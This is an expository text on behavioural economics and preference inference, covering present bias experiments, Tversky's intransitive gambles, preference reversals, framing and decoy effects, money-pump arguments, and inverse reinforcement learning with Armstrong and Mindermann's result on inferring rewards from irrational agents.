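Present bias can produce this reversal even though both snacks arrive together. In Read and van Leeuwen's numerical example, a healthy snack gives a utility of 25 at first and 200 later, and an unhealthy one gives 100 each time. Present bias multiplies delayed benefits by a factor β, here 0.7. If eaten now, the healthy snack is worth 25 + 0.7 × 200 = 165 and the unhealthy one 100 + 0.7 × 100 = 170. When the choice is made a week ahead, all the benefits are delayed, so the healthy snack is worth 0.7 × 225 = 157.5 and the unhealthy one 0.7 × 200 = 140.

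### Work and money

Many experimenters have tested for present bias by offering people a choice between a smaller payment now and a larger one later. But people don't consume money when they receive it. A student who wants to go out tonight can use a credit card, no matter when the experimenter pays her. She may also take the earlier payment because she doubts that the later one will come.

Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2013), in *Working Over Time*, avoided both problems by asking people when they wanted to work. Their 102 participants, recruited at Berkeley, copied rows of blurry Greek letters and completed rows in Tetris. They divided these tasks between two dates a week apart, and the exchange rate varied, so doing one task on the earlier date might save them half a task on the later date, or one and a half. They received $100 for completing the seven-week study, however they divided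 the tasks.

A week before the first date, the 80 people in the main analysis assigned an average of 26.6 tasks to it. When the date came, they accepted only 24.1, or 9.3 per cent fewer. The researchers estimated β at 0.89 for work and 0.97 for money. People who were more present-biased about one were not noticeably more present-biased about the other.

Later reviews support the contrast between money and effort, although they disagree about its size. In *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets* (2019), Imai, Rutter and Camerer combined 220 estimates from experiments in which people divided money or work between dates. The average β, where 1 means no present bias, was about 0.95. It was close to 1 for money and between 0.88 and 0.91 for effort. They also found signs that researchers reported present bias more readily than its absence. One statistical correction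 for this left the effort estimate indistinguishable from 1, but two others left it between 0.90 and 0.93.

Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2025), in *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, covered 86 studies using a wider range of methods. After correcting for selective reporting, they estimated β at 0.938 for money (95 per cent confidence interval 0.905 to 0.972). Their 2021 analysis, *Quasi-Hyperbolic Present Bias*, covered 62 papers and gave a corrected estimate of 0.87, so the estimate has moved towards 1. For other rewards, they now estimate β at 0.750 (0.643 to 0.857). The estimate for effort falls between those for money and for rewards such as food.

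At a β of 0.938, $110 tomorrow is worth about $103 today, so the average participant would wait for it rather than take $100 now. At a β of 0.75, a benefit of 110 tomorrow is worth only 82.5 today, so a person would take 100 now. The reversal in the worked example is therefore more typical of food than of money.

Even these averages depend on what counts as "now". In *How Soon is Now?*, an experiment with 494 people in Kenya, β for money was between 0.902 and 0.924 when the earliest payment reached participants' phones immediately after the session. Present bias disappeared when participants had to wait until the end of the business day. Certainty may matter too, since Reddinger (2025) found far greater present bias over work when a choice was certain to take effect. Most experimenters carry out only one of a participant's many choices, picked at random, so they may underestimate how tempting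 an immediate and certain option is.

### Paying to be held to a plan

A change of mind doesn't show which choice a person stands by. She gives better evidence when she commits herself by restricting her later options. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses has his sailors tie him to the mast because he knows he will want to steer towards the Sirens. Someone who trusted her later choices would have no reason to give up options, unless considering them took effort.

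In *Self-Control at Work*, Supreet Kaur, Michael Kremer and Sendhil Mullainathan describe a year-long experiment with data-entry workers. Some workers chose contracts that penalised low output and paid nothing extra for high output. An ordinary contract would never have paid them less for the same output, but they produced more under the penalty. Workers also tried harder as payday approached, and those whose effort rose most gained most from the contracts.

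After three weeks, Augenblick and colleagues offered participants a way to commit to their plans for the next round of work. Participants could raise the chance that their advance plan would count from 10 to 90 per cent. When this was free, 59 per cent accepted. That is weak evidence by itself that people wanted the commitment, because about half would have accepted if everyone had been indifferent and chosen at random. But those who accepted had earlier cut their work by 3.6 tasks from their plan when the day came, compared with 0.9 among those who declined, which suggests that many understood their own weakness.

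When the commitment cost 25 cents, 91 per cent preferred to stay flexible. The stakes were small, since a task took less than a minute and the commitment would have stopped a typical person from postponing about three minutes' work. But people rarely pay much for commitment in other settings either. A naive person sees no need for it, and a sophisticated one may want to stay flexible in case she falls ill or has an exam.

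Experimenters can measure people's self-knowledge more directly by asking them to predict their later choices. In 2026, Cerrone et al. pointed out that the existing method assumes people have the same present bias, and the same awareness of it, for work as for money.

People sometimes accept a commitment without disapproving of the choices it is meant to prevent. In a study of gym members published in 2022, Mariana Carrera and colleagues found that many of those who took a contract rewarding more visits also took one rewarding fewer. Since they can't have needed protection from both too little exercise and too much, some were probably confused or thought the researchers wanted them to accept.

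### Wanting without liking

A present-biased person who takes the chocolate still enjoys it. The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson, of the University of Michigan, distinguished "wanting", the motivation to pursue something, from "liking", the pleasure of having it.

Many scientists in the 1980s believed that the brain chemical dopamine produced pleasure. In 1989 Berridge, Robinson and Isabel Venier used a toxin to remove nearly all the dopamine from the parts of rats' brains thought to matter most. The rats stopped eating and would have starved without tube feeding. To judge whether the rats still liked food, the researchers watched their faces, because rats, like human babies, lick their lips when they taste sugar and gape when they taste something bitter. When the researchers put sugar water into the rats' mouths, the rats licked their lips as much as before.

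Extra dopamine had the opposite effect. In 2003 Berridge's group reported that mice bred to have more of it ran more eagerly towards a sweet reward but showed no more pleasure when they tasted it. In a 2020 experiment, his group used light to activate neurons in the central amygdala of rats whenever they came near a rod that gave electric shocks. The rats kept returning to touch the rod, although it hurt them each time.

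In 1993, Berridge and Robinson used this separation to explain addiction. They proposed that repeated drug use makes the dopamine system more sensitive, so the drug and sights associated with it trigger increasingly strong wanting. The brain circuits for pleasure don't become more sensitive in the same way, and the user may enjoy each dose less as his body gets used to it. When someone eats her fill, wanting and liking normally fall together, but an addict can want a drug more without enjoying it more.

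The human evidence is less direct. Some people with Parkinson's disease begin to gamble or shop compulsively when they take drugs that imitate dopamine. In a large 2010 study, 17 per cent of patients on such drugs had a problem of this kind, compared with 7 per cent of other patients. In a small 1991 experiment, former heroin users worked for morphine injections too weak for them to feel any effect, but not for salt water injections. Marco Leyton and colleagues found in 2005 that lowering dopamine reduced cocaine users' craving without reducing their high.

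If addiction makes the dopamine system more sensitive, as the theory holds, addicts should release more dopamine when they take a stimulant, but several brain-scan studies of people dependent on cocaine found that they released less. Berridge and Robinson answer that sensitisation depends on context, and that a scanner has none of the sights that normally set off a craving. To test this, researchers would need to scan addicts while showing them such cues. The animal experiments establish that wanting and liking can separate, but they don't show how often this happens outside addiction and brain disease.

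### Decision utility and experienced utility

Kahneman made a similar distinction for economists. In a 1997 paper with Wakker and Rakesh Sarin, he defined decision utility as the weight a person gives an outcome when choosing, which an observer infers from her choices. Experienced utility is how good or bad the outcome feels while it lasts. Total experienced utility over an episode is the sum of the feelings at each moment, so prolonging a pain makes the episode worse.

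People don't always choose the experience with the least total pain. In an experiment published by Kahneman and colleagues in 1993, 32 students held a hand in painfully cold water twice. One trial lasted 60 seconds at 14°C. The other added 30 seconds to this, during which the water warmed to 15°C but was still unpleasant. When asked which trial to repeat, 69 per cent chose the longer one, probably because they remembered it by its milder ending. For them, the longer trial had a higher decision utility (the value implied by their choice), although it contained more pain.

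These students seem to have misremembered their pain, and people who expect lasting happiness from a raise may be mispredicting how they will feel. Berridge has argued that cravings can be different, because an addict may correctly expect the next dose to disappoint him and still take it. A student who saw a second-by-second record of her pain might choose the shorter trial, but better information about the pleasure would not change the addict's choice.

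Neither decision utility nor experienced utility always matches what a person prefers. If a preference is a comparative evaluation, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines it, an addict can judge that he would be better off without the drug and take it anyway. Equating his preference with his decision utility would rule out that conflict, because whatever he took would count as what he preferred. A mother who sits up all night with a sick child would feel better asleep, but she would rather be with the child and doesn't regret it, so her preference differs from her experienced utility.

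One alternative is to define a person's preference as what she would choose if she were calm and well informed. That fits the mother, Ulysses and the addict who wants to quit, but it favours one of the person's points of view over another.

### Whether the calmer self is right

In the worked example, the woman prefers $110 to $100 on every day of the year before the first payment, but switches to the $100 on the day itself. Economists often treat her long-run preference as the real one and the exception as a mistake. They can point out that she might pay to stop herself from taking the $100, and would probably regret taking it.

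But someone planning a year ahead also finds it easy to be patient, because she doesn't have to start waiting yet. Someone choosing a snack just after lunch is calm, but also poorly informed about being hungry. In Read and van Leeuwen's experiment, people who chose during a hungry afternoon were much less likely to pick fruit for the next one than people who chose after lunch. People may also change their minds on the day because they have learned something new. A student who postpones her Greek letters may have just found out that she has an essay due.

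Regret is not a clear guide to which choice was better, because it depends on when people are asked. In 2006 Ran Kivetz and Anat Keinan reported that people's guilt about indulging themselves faded with time, while their regret at having missed out on pleasures grew. A student who works through the holidays may be glad of it in January and sorry years later, even if she is calm both times.

A 1984 study of childbirth shows how hard it can be to decide which of a person's conflicting preferences should count. Jay Christensen-Szalanski asked 18 women about anaesthesia before, during and after labour. A month beforehand and in early labour, they tended to want to avoid it. During active labour, many wanted it, but a month after the birth they again preferred to avoid it. The preferences from the three calmer times agree, but the women did not have to bear the pain of active labour when they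 stated them. A woman looking back a month later is not an impartial judge either, since she may remember the pain as inaccurately as the students remembered the cold water.

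## Preferences that cycle, reverse or follow the wording, 1969 to 2026

The women in the childbirth study changed their minds as their pain changed. People also contradict themselves within an hour, while their situation stays the same. They choose A over B, B over C and C over A, put a higher price on the bet they like less, or change their answer when an experimenter rewords the question. To learn what such a person prefers, an observer must work out whether she is applying a settled ranking carelessly or has no ranking.

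### Tversky's cycles

Before 1969, several experimenters had looked for cyclic preferences without finding a clear case. In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) tried to produce them with five specially designed gambles.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
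| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

He gave the prizes as numbers but showed the chance of winning as the black part of a disc, so neighbouring gambles such as a and b looked almost equally likely to pay. He expected some people to ignore these small differences and take the bigger prize. They would then prefer a to b, b to c, c to d and d to e. But the difference in chances between a and e was easy to see, so they would prefer e to a.

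Eighteen Harvard undergraduates took a preliminary test, and Tversky kept the eight whose choices leaned towards this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each chose between every pair of gambles 20 times. Six of the eight made choices that formed a cycle, and for five of them the result was statistically significant by his test. One student chose a over b 75 per cent of the time, b over c 85 per cent, c over d 80 per cent and d over e 85 per cent, but also chose e over a 85 per cent of the time.

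Because Tversky selected these students for their tendency to cycle, the experiment can't show how common cycles are. He also gave a single session to 36 unscreened students, and 13 of them met his screening criterion with these gambles. When he doubled the steps between the chances, only 6 did, so the pattern depends on differences that are hard to see.

In another of his experiments, students chose between college applicants with different scores for intelligence, emotional stability and social skills. None of them realised that their choices formed cycles. One student who saw his own record said he must have made a mistake. But when he heard the rule that could have produced his choices, he called it "a reasonable way to make choices".

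People's preferences can cycle even when they take every difference into account. Suppose someone compares two gambles feature by feature. A gamble gets 2 points for each step by which its prize is bigger, and the square of the number of steps by which its chances are better. Between neighbours, the person prefers the gamble with the bigger prize, by 2 points to 1. Between a and e, which are four steps apart, the person prefers the one with the better chances, by 16 points to 8. Tversky proved that when options differ in three or more features, people who compare them feature by feature are sure to avoid cycles only if they weigh every difference in proportion to its size.

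### When a cycle is only noise

Tversky counted one gamble as preferred to another if a person chose it more than half the time. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober argued in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011) that this definition can produce a cycle from transitive choices.

The flat-hunter ranks the flats ABC on rent, BCA on light and CAB on the journey to work. Suppose she now cares about only one of these each day, and about each equally often. Her ranking is transitive every day, but over many days she chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, each two-thirds of the time.

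A better test asks whether any mixture of transitive rankings could produce the choices. Let P(xy) be the share of times that a person chooses x over y. If every choice comes from some transitive ranking, then

P(xy) + P(yz) − P(xz) ≤ 1.

On a single day, each term is 1 or 0. The left side could exceed 1 only if she ranked x above y and y above z but not x above z, which transitivity forbids. Its average over many days therefore cannot exceed 1 either. For the flat-hunter, the sum is ⅔ + ⅔ − ⅓ = 1, exactly the limit. Someone who chooses A over B and B over C 90 per cent of the time, but A over C only 70 per cent of the time, has a sum of 1.1. No mixture of transitive rankings can produce his choices, although he shows no cycle by Tversky's definition.

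Tversky's results look less striking by this standard. A student who switched evenly among the rankings abcde, bcdea, cdeab, deabc and eabcd would choose a over b, b over c, c over d, d over e, and e over a 80 per cent of the time. The student described above averaged 82 per cent on these five pairs, and with only 20 choices per pair, chance could easily explain the difference. Regenwetter and colleagues found that six of the eight students exceeded the limit, but only one by a statistically significant amount.

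Regenwetter and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 18 students they had not screened, and added two new sets of gambles. Two of the 54 resulting records broke the limit significantly, about as many as chance would produce. But both came from the same person, who may really have had cyclic preferences.

The mixture explanation also has a weakness. To choose around the circle nearly 80 per cent of the time, a student must use almost nothing but those five rankings, and it is hard to see why anyone would sometimes rank the gambles e, a, b, c, d. One of Tversky's students gave a simple reason for cycling. He took the bigger prize when the chances were close and the better chance when they were far apart.

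Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, points out another assumption, that people draw a ranking at random for each choice. If they don't, the overall percentages can hide real cycles. Someone whose preferences cycled in one direction in half the sessions and in the opposite direction in the rest would choose each option in a pair half the time and pass the test.

Researchers can avoid this problem by asking every question twice and checking whether people repeat the same cycle. Suppose someone really ranks A above B and B above C, but answers each question wrongly 10 per cent of the time. She will appear to cycle in about 9 per cent of rounds of three questions, but will show the same cycle in two successive rounds only 0.7 per cent of the time. With the same error rate, someone whose preferences really are cyclic will repeat her cycle 53 per cent of the time.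 Birnbaum and Schmidt used this approach in *Testing transitivity in choice under risk* (2009), with gambles designed to test two explanations of Allais's problem. Few people repeated a cycle, and the results were consistent with nobody having cyclic preferences.

Not everyone accepts that cycles are this rare. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, reviewed six replications of Tversky's gambles and found that a model in which people compare gambles feature by feature fitted most people's choices very well. Many people cycled as the model predicted, though only by the majority definition that Regenwetter and colleagues reject. Some people may well cycle when gambles are spaced as Tversky's were, but there is little evidence that most people cycle in ordinary choices.

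### Bets that people choose one way and price the other

Experimenters can produce contradictions much more easily by changing how people express a preference. They have used pairs of bets like this one, with almost equal average payoffs.

| Bet | Chance of winning | Otherwise | Average payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 35/36 chance of $4 | Lose $1 | $3.86 |
| Long shot | 11/36 chance of $16 | Lose $1.50 | $3.85 |

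Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, found that people often choose a safe bet over a long shot but put a higher price on the long shot. A woman who does this might price the safe bet at $3.50 and the long shot at $5. If both prices accurately reflect what the bets are worth to her, then because she prefers the safe bet, by transitivity she should prefer $3.50 to $5.

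Lichtenstein and Slovic suggest that people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting downwards for its other features. The $16 prize therefore strongly influences the price of the long shot. Choosing between two bets offers no such starting point, so the size of the prize matters less. Lichtenstein and Slovic did not think this behaviour had to be called irrational, but they thought it cast doubt on expected utility as a description of what people do.

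In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit this finding as a problem for economics. They listed possible explanations, including that participants had no money at stake, were indifferent between the bets, or distrusted psychologists. They paid participants according to their decisions and let them say they were indifferent. Reversals were more common with real money than without it. When paid participants chose the safe bet, they put a higher price on the long shot about 70 per cent of the time. The opposite reversal was much rarer.

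Most preference reversals come from bad pricing, although they look like cycles. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman showed this in 1990 by also having people choose between each bet and a fixed sum that lay between their two prices, such as $3.75 for the woman above. If she takes $3.75 over the long shot, her price of $5 was too high. If she takes the safe bet over $3.75, her price of $3.50 was too low. She has cyclic preferences only if she takes the long shot over $3.75, $3.75 over the safe bet, and the safe bet over the long shot. About two-thirds of reversals came from overpricing the long shot alone, and only about a tenth were cycles.

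As with Oprea's mirrors, carelessness could produce some of this overpricing. A person who names a random price between zero and the top prize will ask, on average, about $8 for the long shot and $2 for the safe bet.

### Saving lives and letting people die

In 1981 Tversky and Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people. One group could choose a programme that would save 200 people for certain, or one with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The other group saw the same programmes described by the number of deaths, so the certain option was that 400 people would die. In the first group 72 per cent chose the certain option, but in the second only 22 per cent did.

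Psychologists call this a framing effect. It fits prospect theory, because "save" presents the outcomes as gains and "die" presents them as losses, which people usually take more risks to avoid. Each participant saw only one version, so none of them gave contradictory answers. But experimenters assigned the versions at random, so if people had settled rankings, the two large groups should have given similar answers.

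An international team repeated the problem in 36 samples, with more than 6,000 participants, and reported in 2014 that the effect was real but about half its original size. Some psychologists think that the two versions differ in meaning. A reader might take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, which would make the certain option more attractive. In 2014 David Mandel reported that the effect disappeared when he specified that exactly 200 people would be saved. But Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson had also added "exactly" in their own tests and still found the effect, so ambiguous wording seems unlikely to explain all of it.

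### The decoy effect

Adding an option that nobody wants can also change what people choose. Suppose a shop sells basic headphones for $40 and better ones for $60, then adds a third pair that costs $65 and sounds slightly worse than the $60 pair. In 1982 Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto reported that such a decoy makes people more likely to choose the option that clearly beats it, here the $60 pair.

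A person whose ranking changes but is always transitive cannot behave like this. Any ranking that puts the $60 pair first among three also puts it first among two, so adding a third pair cannot make her choose it more often. The decoy effect is therefore evidence against the mixtures of rankings that explain many of Tversky's cycles, unless she learns something about the headphones from the decoy.

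The decoy effect is less reliable than its fame suggests. In 2014 Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin found that decoys worked when people saw the options described in numbers but mostly failed when people saw pictures. The same year, Sybil Yang and Michael Lynn reported 91 attempts to produce the effect, of which only 11 clearly succeeded. Huber, Payne and Puto replied that a decoy works only if people notice that another option is better than it and do not already have a strong preference.

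### How consistent ordinary spending is

Experimenters design gambles and decoys to produce inconsistent choices, so these studies may exaggerate how inconsistent people are. Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, gave 1,182 Dutch adults a more neutral task. In each of 25 rounds, a participant divided points between two accounts, knowing that only one, picked at random, would count. The exchange rate varied, so adding a point to one account might mean giving up two in the other. At the end, the computer picked one round, and the participant received €0.25 for each point in the account that counted.

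The researchers checked these choices against GARP, which tests a set of purchases for contradictory cycles. Participants had to spend their whole budget and the points were worth money, so satiation is unlikely to explain a violation.

The average score on Afriat's efficiency index was 0.881, so the researchers had to shrink participants' budgets by about 12 per cent on average to remove the contradictions. In an earlier experiment, 93 students and staff at Berkeley averaged 0.954, even though they faced 50 choices and so had more chances to contradict themselves. Among the Dutch participants, people who were younger, richer or better educated scored higher. The largest of these differences, between young and old, was 5.1 percentage points.

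Choi and colleagues then compared the scores with household wealth, leaving out pensions. Among households with similar incomes and education, those in which the person who managed the money scored one standard deviation higher had 15 to 19 per cent more wealth. Allowing for income in earlier years made little difference. This doesn't prove that consistency makes people richer, since a careful person might both score well on a repetitive online task and keep better track of her savings.

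A consistent participant can still choose badly, for example by always putting all her points in the same account, even when it is the expensive one. To detect such choices, Choi and colleagues added a mirror image of each person's choices to the record, with the accounts and their prices swapped. Since both accounts were equally likely to count, a sensible person's combined record should still be consistent. The average consistency score fell to 0.733.

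Supermarket records suggest that many everyday contradictions would cost shoppers little money. Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, measured each contradiction by how much money a trader could make from it. The shopper who bought apples and pears, for example, paid 5 coins for each of her two bundles. A trader could buy each bundle on the day it cost 4 and sell it to her for 5. He would make 2 coins from the 10 she spent, so her money-pump index is 20 per cent.

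Echenique and colleagues studied the food purchases of 494 American households over two years. Of these households, 396 violated GARP at least once, but the index was typically about 6 per cent of a household's food spending, or $12.80 out of $213 a month. The researchers could not rule out that errors in the recorded prices, such as missing discounts, caused all the violations, but they acknowledge that their test tends to miss real ones.

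A violation can look small on one index and large on another. Suppose a shopper's three purchases in a cycle cost 10 cents, 10 cents and $1, and the bundles she passed over would have cost 10 cents, 10 cents and 1 cent. She scores a perfect 1 on Afriat's index, because if her budgets were any smaller she could not have afforded the 10-cent alternatives, and the cycle would break. The money-pump index adds up the differences between what she paid and what the alternatives cost, which come to 99 cents of the $1.20 she spent, or about 83 per cent.

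### Can a trader really pump money?

The money pump is also the best-known argument that cyclic preferences are irrational. Someone who prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x, and who starts with z, pays to swap z for y, y for x, and x for z, and so ends up with z again and less money.

The argument assumes that he considers only one swap at a time. In 1986 the philosopher Frederic Schick objected that a man who foresees the whole series may refuse to complete it. Suppose he knows that the trader will offer y for z, then x for y, then z for x. If he accepts x, he will swap it for z at the end. He therefore stops at y, having paid one fee for something he prefers to z.

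Wlodek Rabinowicz answered in 2000 with a more persistent trader, who comes three times and each time offers whatever the man prefers to what he then holds. On the last visit, the man will swap whatever he has. If he holds y on the second visit, he can keep it and end with x, or swap it for x and end with z. He prefers z to x, so he swaps. On the first visit he holds z, and by the same reasoning he will end with x if he refuses and with z if he accepts. He accepts, and after three swaps he has his original z and has paid three fees, although he foresaw everything.

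He could still avoid losing money by deciding at the start to refuse every offer and keeping to that decision. The money pump is therefore a risk for someone who makes each choice afresh. A person who can stick to a plan may have cyclic preferences without losing anything, so the argument gives them much less reason to change those preferences.

People may also learn from their losses. In 1990 Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu traded repeatedly with participants who priced bets inconsistently, taking money from them each time. Most of the reversals disappeared after a few rounds. This shows that people can avoid a money pump once they notice it, but the participants may have learned only to name safer prices. Outside the laboratory, an inconsistent shopper rarely meets a trader who knows her preferences well enough to exploit them.

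### Letting people correct themselves

In a study published in 2022, Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck asked participants which rules they wanted their decisions to follow. The rules included transitivity and independence, stated in plain language. Participants then chose between lotteries. If their choices broke a rule they had endorsed, the researchers showed them the conflict and let them change the choices, drop the rule or leave both as they were.

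Most participants wanted to follow the standard rules, and many revised their choices to fit them. Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered opposite rules to check that participants weren't agreeing to any rule they were shown, and far fewer people endorsed those. Many of the violations were therefore mistakes by the participants' own standards.

The result seems to conflict with Slovic and Tversky's finding that many people rejected Savage's reasoning about Allais's problem. One difference is that Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants had already committed to a rule, which may have made them more eager to appear consistent. A general rule can also sound attractive until a person sees what it requires in a particular case. Some participants left their conflicts unresolved, and an observer has no clear reason to give those participants' rule more weight than their choice.

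### Noise, construction or missing preferences

If people have stable preferences but make random mistakes, they should give varying answers to a repeated question, correct errors when they see them, and make fewer errors with experience. These predictions fit the supermarket records, most of the evidence on cycles, and the behavior of many of Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants. They fit the disease problem badly, because random mistakes should not depend on whether the question describes the outcomes as lives saved or as deaths.

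Many psychologists conclude that people often construct a preference when they are asked for it, using whatever the question makes prominent. In an experiment published in 2003, Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked students whether they would pay a sum equal to the last two digits of their social security number for various goods, and then asked for the most they would pay. Students with higher digits offered more. Yet nearly all offered more for the better of two similar products, so their prices were consistent with one another even though an arbitrary number had influenced them. Later replications found that the digits had a much weaker effect.

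A person who constructs her preferences can therefore look consistent. Choi and colleagues note that people may use a simple rule to cope with a complicated task, and that their choices may then reveal a ranking that differs from their true one. A high score on Afriat's index shows that some ranking fits a person's choices, but not that she had that ranking before she began choosing.

*The Theory of Weak Revealed Preference* (Aguiar, Hjertstrand and Serrano, 2019) builds a theory of demand in which the consumer uses a different utility function for each pair of situations she compares. No two of her purchases contradict each other, but three or more can form a cycle. The paper shows that an observer can still draw some conclusions about what is good for her.

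A person may also not have ranked some options at all, even as equally good. Most experiments cannot detect this because they make people choose. Regenwetter and colleagues criticise this format for ruling out both indifference and the absence of a preference, especially when gambles involve difficult trade-offs. Suppose a graduate can't decide between a job in law and a job in music. If she is indifferent, adding $100 a year to the law salary should make her choose law. If it doesn't, she has not ranked the two jobs, and her choice may depend on who asks and how.

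Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva found signs of this kind of uncertainty in an experiment published in 2017. They asked people the same question three times in a row and told them so. Most people changed their answer at least once, mainly when neither option was clearly better. Forgetfulness can't explain this, and carelessness would have affected the easy questions too. But someone who is exactly indifferent might also vary her answers, and some people may have liked spreading their bets across both options.

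Lacking a preference can also cost a person money. The graduate might exchange the law job with the extra $100 for the music job, and later exchange that for the law job without the extra money. Neither exchange goes against a preference, but together they leave her $100 a year worse off. She can avoid this loss without ranking law against music, as long as she remembers what she has given up and refuses anything she knows is worse than that.

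## Inferring what people want from inconsistent choices, 2000 to 2026

A friend picking a job for the undecided graduate would have to guess what she wants from choices she might not repeat. AI researchers face the same difficulty when they build machines that learn people's goals by watching them. Early methods assumed that people choose perfectly. Later ones allow for random mistakes, particular biases or circular preferences, but each relies on some assumption about people that behaviour alone cannot confirm.

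### Working backwards from behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a machine learns by trial and error to earn a high total from a reward function, which scores each action in each situation. Programmers can easily write one for chess, where a win scores 1 and a loss 0, but not for housework. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell studied the reverse problem of finding a reward function from someone's behaviour, assuming that this behaviour earns the highest possible total.

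A man who walks to work along the river instead of taking the shorter main road may like the river or dislike the traffic. His choice also fits a reward of zero for everything, because if nothing matters to him, every route is equally good. A constant reward fits any behaviour, just as a constant utility function fits any purchases. Ng and Russell therefore preferred rewards under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by a wide margin. That rule excludes the constant reward, but it can make a slight liking for the river look like a strong one.

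Some of the remaining ambiguity is harmless. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) explain in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that adding a constant to every reward, or doubling every reward, leaves the person's ranking unchanged. An observer can reduce other ambiguities by watching the person in different environments. If the man still walks by the river on a day when the main road is closed to cars, traffic wasn't his only reason. This method works only if he chooses well in every environment.

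### Allowing for random mistakes

Most researchers now assume that people choose better options more often, with random error. In the Boltzmann-rational model, the probability of choosing option a is

P(a) = e^(βR(a)) / (e^(βR(a)) + e^(βR(b)) + …),

where R is the reward and the sum covers every available option. The number β measures how reliably the person chooses. If tea is worth 2 to her and coffee 1, she picks tea 50 per cent of the time when β is 0, 73 per cent when it is 1, and 95 per cent when it is 3. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, called a version of this model for sequences of decisions the most popular form of inverse reinforcement learning.

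A constant reward no longer fits all behaviour, because it implies that people choose at random. The observer can also learn something about how strong a preference is. If a woman picks tea 73 per cent of the time, β times the difference in reward is ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1. But her choices reveal only this product, not β and the difference separately, so she may slightly prefer tea and choose carefully, or strongly prefer it and choose carelessly.

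The model allows only for random mistakes. Suppose a woman plans every morning to eat fruit but takes chocolate on nine afternoons out of ten. An observer who sees only the afternoons will conclude that she prefers chocolate, and he will grow more confident as he sees more of them, even if she really wants fruit.

### One behaviour, five explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann asked what an observer could learn about a person without assuming anything about how rational she is. They modelled her as a reward function, R, which describes what she wants, and a planner, p, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all her biases. Together these produce her policy, π = p(R), which is what she would do in every situation. They considered the best case for the observer, in which he already knows her whole policy and has nothing left to learn by watching her.

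The table applies their argument to a woman who chooses fruit when ordering a week ahead and chocolate when choosing for now.

| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Fruit, because of its later benefits | With present bias |
| To follow her policy, which earns 1 each time, while anything else earns 0 | Rationally, by taking the highest reward |
| To depart from her policy, because following it earns −1 and anything else earns 0 | Perversely, by taking the lowest reward |
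| Nothing, because every reward is 0 | By fixed habit, whatever the rewards are |
| The opposite of the first row, with every reward multiplied by −1 | By multiplying every reward by −1 again, then choosing as in the first row |

All five explanations predict the same choices. The last works for any pair of planner and reward. Armstrong and Mindermann define the reversed planner −p by −p(R) = p(−R), so −p(−R) = p(R), and reversing both the planner and the reward leaves the choices unchanged. They also show that every reward function fits every policy, because there is always a planner that produces the policy whatever the reward, so we can't rule out anything a person might want from behaviour alone.

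A machine that acted on the wrong explanation could do a lot of damage. Suppose it must give the woman fruit or chocolate, and each could be worth anything from −1 to 1 to her. Giving her fruit could leave her 2 worse off than giving her chocolate. Flipping a coin limits the worst average loss to 1, and the machine can't do better without more information. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which shows that whatever the machine does, there is some reward function under which it loses at least half the most it could lose.

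### Why simplicity doesn't choose between them

The habit and policy-following explanations look contrived, but they are very simple by the measure Armstrong and Mindermann used. That measure, Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Preferring the simplest theory that fits the data, as scientists often do, therefore doesn't rule these explanations out.

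Suppose someone has written a program for the simplest explanation. A short extra instruction can run its planner on its reward to get the policy. Another can turn that policy into the habit explanation by adding "do this whatever the reward", or into the rational explanation by adding "score 1 for doing this". Both explanations are therefore at most slightly longer than the simplest one. Turning the sensible explanation into the reversed one takes only two minus signs.

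Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is much longer than the contrived ones, because it has to include which choices are mistakes and how large those mistakes are. One example is the students who offered more for goods when their social security numbers ended in high digits. Their policy specifies what they would offer, but a sensible explanation must also specify how much of each offer was error. People disagree about such judgements, as they did about Savage's argument on Allais's problem.

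This part of the argument is informal and could be wrong. The shortest way to generate a person's behaviour may be to simulate her real wants and biases. The habit explanation would then be slightly longer than the sensible one, since it would contain the same program plus an instruction. But that small difference would be a weak reason to trust a machine with her interests, because the reversed explanation would still be almost as short as the sensible one, and a different programming language could change which of the two was shorter.

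### What a few assumptions can do

When Armstrong presented the result on the web forum LessWrong, he described an agent that presses one button until an outsider presses a switch, and then presses another. The agent may like the first button, in which case the switch overrides its wishes. It may like the second, in which case the switch lets it do what it wanted all along. Or the switch may change what it likes. The same three explanations could apply to a woman who turns down fruit when she becomes hungry.

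One reader replied that ordinary assumptions about people rule out the absurd explanations. That morning he had picked up a knife and made a sandwich instead of stabbing himself. The perverse explanation implies that he wanted to be stabbed, and the indifferent one implies that he did not care. Requiring rewards to roughly match what people do in such easy cases would exclude both.

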